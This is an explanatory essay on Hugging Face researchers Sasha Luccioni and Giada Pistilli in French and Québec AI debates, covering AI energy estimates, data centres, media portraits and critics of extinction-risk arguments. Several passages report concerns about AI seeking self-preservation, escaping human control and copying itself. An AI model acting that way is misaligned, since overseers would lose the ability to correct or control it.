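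Agence France-Presse interviewed Luccioni at a Montréal conference in September 2024. In the English version that NDTV published, she warned that generative AI uses 30 times more energy than a traditional search engine and called its use for web searches "particularly disappointing".

That ratio needs the same caution as the tenfold comparison, which she and her co-authors later traced to a weak basis. Given Google's figure for its median Gemini prompt, the ratio would be correct only if a search now used 0.008 Wh. The objection to using a large model for a simple task can still be valid even if the ratio is wrong.

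Agence Science-Presse's *IA et sobriété numérique au Québec* (2026), a programme from October, is about the digital companies that Québec attracts with cheap electricity. If data centres continue to multiply, they could cancel the gains from electric transport by 2050.

Carbon accounting alone would miss much of this problem. Québec gets nearly all its electricity from dams, so a tool such as CodeCarbon would record very low emissions for a data centre there. But if electricity is scarce, the data centre may use power that could have replaced petrol. One kilowatt-hour moves an electric car roughly five kilometres, and a petrol car emits about a kilogram of carbon dioxide over that distance. The data centre might therefore harm the climate far more than its own emissions suggest.

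The comparison depends on whether Québec really runs short of electricity and whether drivers would otherwise have switched to electric cars. It must also include what the data centre would emit elsewhere. On a grid like the one that powered GPT-3's training, at 429 grams per kilowatt-hour, the same computing would emit less than half of what the car would save.

### Luccioni and Bengio

Yoshua Bengio, Luccioni's former supervisor and the founder of the AI research institute Mila, also lives in Montréal. Fortune (2025) reported his concern that companies racing for dominance might build machines with "preservation goals" of their own.

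Québec's public research fund helped pay for *Interdisciplinary Dialogues*, a publication on the major risks of generative AI whose first issue opens with Bengio's views. Lyse Langlois writes in her introduction that Bengio thinks AI could reach human-level intelligence within about two decades. The province's institutions have thus supported discussion of catastrophic risk as well as energy.

Bengio and Luccioni differ mainly over which dangers should come first. Bengio's list of dangers in University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024) includes disinformation, surveillance and systemic discrimination as well as loss of control. Luccioni does not deny that AI could become dangerous in ways nobody can foresee. At the Paris hearing where Pistilli spoke, Éric Salobir, who runs the Human Technology Foundation, said that people usually agree on a list of values but disagree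 about how to rank them.

Bengio and Luccioni have had no known direct public exchange about extinction. She criticised the two appeals he signed in 2023, but she was responding to the texts and their many signatories rather than to him personally. Bengio's institute, Mila, now has a partnership with Luccioni's new firm, the Sustainable AI Group. In Mila's announcement, Luccioni recalled that she had joined the institute in 2019 to contribute to "its mission of responsible AI".

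Luccioni has also worked with people whose concerns are closer to his. Mila's page *Sasha Luccioni* lists "Open Problems in Technical AI Governance", which she and Solaiman wrote with more than two dozen others. One of them was Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation, Palisade Research, studies how AI systems might escape human control. The paper covers the technical work needed to govern AI, which people can do together without agreeing on the odds of extinction.

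### How journalists present them

In a portrait for the French magazine *Revue XXI*, Gastineau presents Pistilli as a "vigie", or lookout, inside a technology company. He describes her drinking coffee in an office with beanbags and a games console, checking models for discrimination and incitement to violence, and passing them to a colleague in California when she needs someone to read the code. He cites the philosophers employed at Anthropic and DeepMind as proof that her subject, once a "non-topic", now offers careers, and he does not present her as an opponent of Silicon Valley.

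The portrait is friendly and sometimes inaccurate. Gastineau writes that Pistilli had a version of ChatGPT shut down after someone trained it on 4chan. Gastineau must mean GPT-4chan, which appeared five months before ChatGPT and was not a version of it. Gastineau does not mention extinction or ask what Pistilli would do if her findings threatened her employer's business.

Other outlets put Giada Pistilli's academic work first. The French science review Polytechnique Insights introduces her as a philosopher and doctoral student at a laboratory linked to the CNRS, the national research body, before mentioning Hugging Face. Pistilli sometimes combines the two roles. In a post in French about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, she argued that the American chip embargo had forced it to build a more frugal model, then added that Hugging Face was preparing to reproduce the model.

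Journalists usually present Luccioni as a scientist. The English service of France 24 called her "a leading scientist in AI ethics and sustainability" and mentioned her position at Hugging Face second. Hemmadi (2026), writing in English for the Canadian business site The Logic, called her "a prominent Montreal AI researcher" when she started her firm. Her energy measurements justify calling her a scientist, and one of them gave a poor result for Hugging Face's own SmolLM3. But her new firm sells advice on sustainable AI, so journalists should now mention that interest when they quote her on the subject.

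### French critics and other French sceptics

The French-language debate also includes people who fear extinction from AI. Obsant (2026) lists Maxime Fournes, the president of Pause IA, among the people worth following on the dangers of AI. Fournes wants to pause AI development until people have agreed on rules. Pistilli similarly asked for limits before anyone builds AGI, but she did not call for existing research to stop.

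The Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, a non-profit in Paris, helped organise an international appeal in September 2025 for "red lines" that AI must not cross. It argues that governments need to agree on some limits before a disaster, because certain mistakes cannot be reversed. The appeal's examples of possible limits included mass surveillance and systems that copy themselves, so it does not fit the charge that fear of extinction crowds out all other concerns. The centre is not known to have debated Pistilli or Luccioni directly.

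The podcaster Jestin (2025) argues from authority in *IA : "un risque existentiel non négligeable"*, pointing out that the three most cited AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, are all worried, and that one of them puts the risk of extinction above 50 per cent. Citations show that other scientists have used a researcher's work, not that he forecasts well. Still, the marketing argument doesn't explain Hinton's warnings any better than Bengio's, because Hinton left Google before he signed the extinction statement.

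Le Grand Continent, a French review of politics and ideas, published a long interview with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with its own commentary. He called AI safety the most important problem people face, because they are creating something that could replace or even destroy them. French readers can therefore read the case for extinction risk at length instead of relying on its critics' summaries.

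French scepticism about superintelligence is also older than Hugging Face. An essay in La Vie des idées (2025) treats the pause letter's "digital minds" as part of a mythology and draws on the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who criticised mythical ideas about machines in the 1960s. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, publicised the distraction argument further in February 2026, when he told French media that such talk from American AI executives was mostly a diversion. His company competes with theirs, which gave him a commercial reason to say so.

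### Evidence of influence

Hugging Face influences French institutions most clearly through its software. In *Les pratiques open source en intelligence artificielle* (2024), the CNIL, France's data protection authority, discusses how developers build AI from shared components and names Hugging Face's Transformers library as the usual way to download a trained model. This confirms that French developers depend on the company's tools, but does not imply that the CNIL shares Hugging Face researchers' views on extinction risk from AI.

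France's environment agency, Ademe, has come closer to Luccioni's position. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Impacts environnementaux de l’IA générative, les principaux enseignements de l’avis de l’Ademe* (2026) reports that the agency's opinion on generative AI stresses the urgency of measuring the technology's impacts better and controlling the growth of its use. Luccioni had argued for both, but so had others, and an environment agency has its own reasons to measure pollution. A citation of her figures would be better evidence of her influence than their agreement.

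At the Paris hearing, Pénélope Komitès, the deputy mayor responsible for innovation, called Pistilli and Salobir's remarks extremely inspiring. She was considering an ethics committee and a charter for the city's use of AI. Officials consulted Pistilli at the hearing, but this doesn't show that they later adopted her advice. The published transcript garbles the name of BigScience, and the footnote about its charter instead cites the ethical charter of Bloom, an ocean conservation charity.

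It has not been established whether parliamentary reports in France or Québec cite the researchers. The only clear link to a public intellectual is Pistilli's citation of the philosopher Éric Sadin on the "technoeconomy", in which the search for profit drives technical development. Sadin had been criticising AI for years when Libération (2025) interviewed him about a new book, in which he treats generative AI as a turning point in the human condition. That claim is much larger than Pistilli's, and Sadin reached it independently of Hugging Face.
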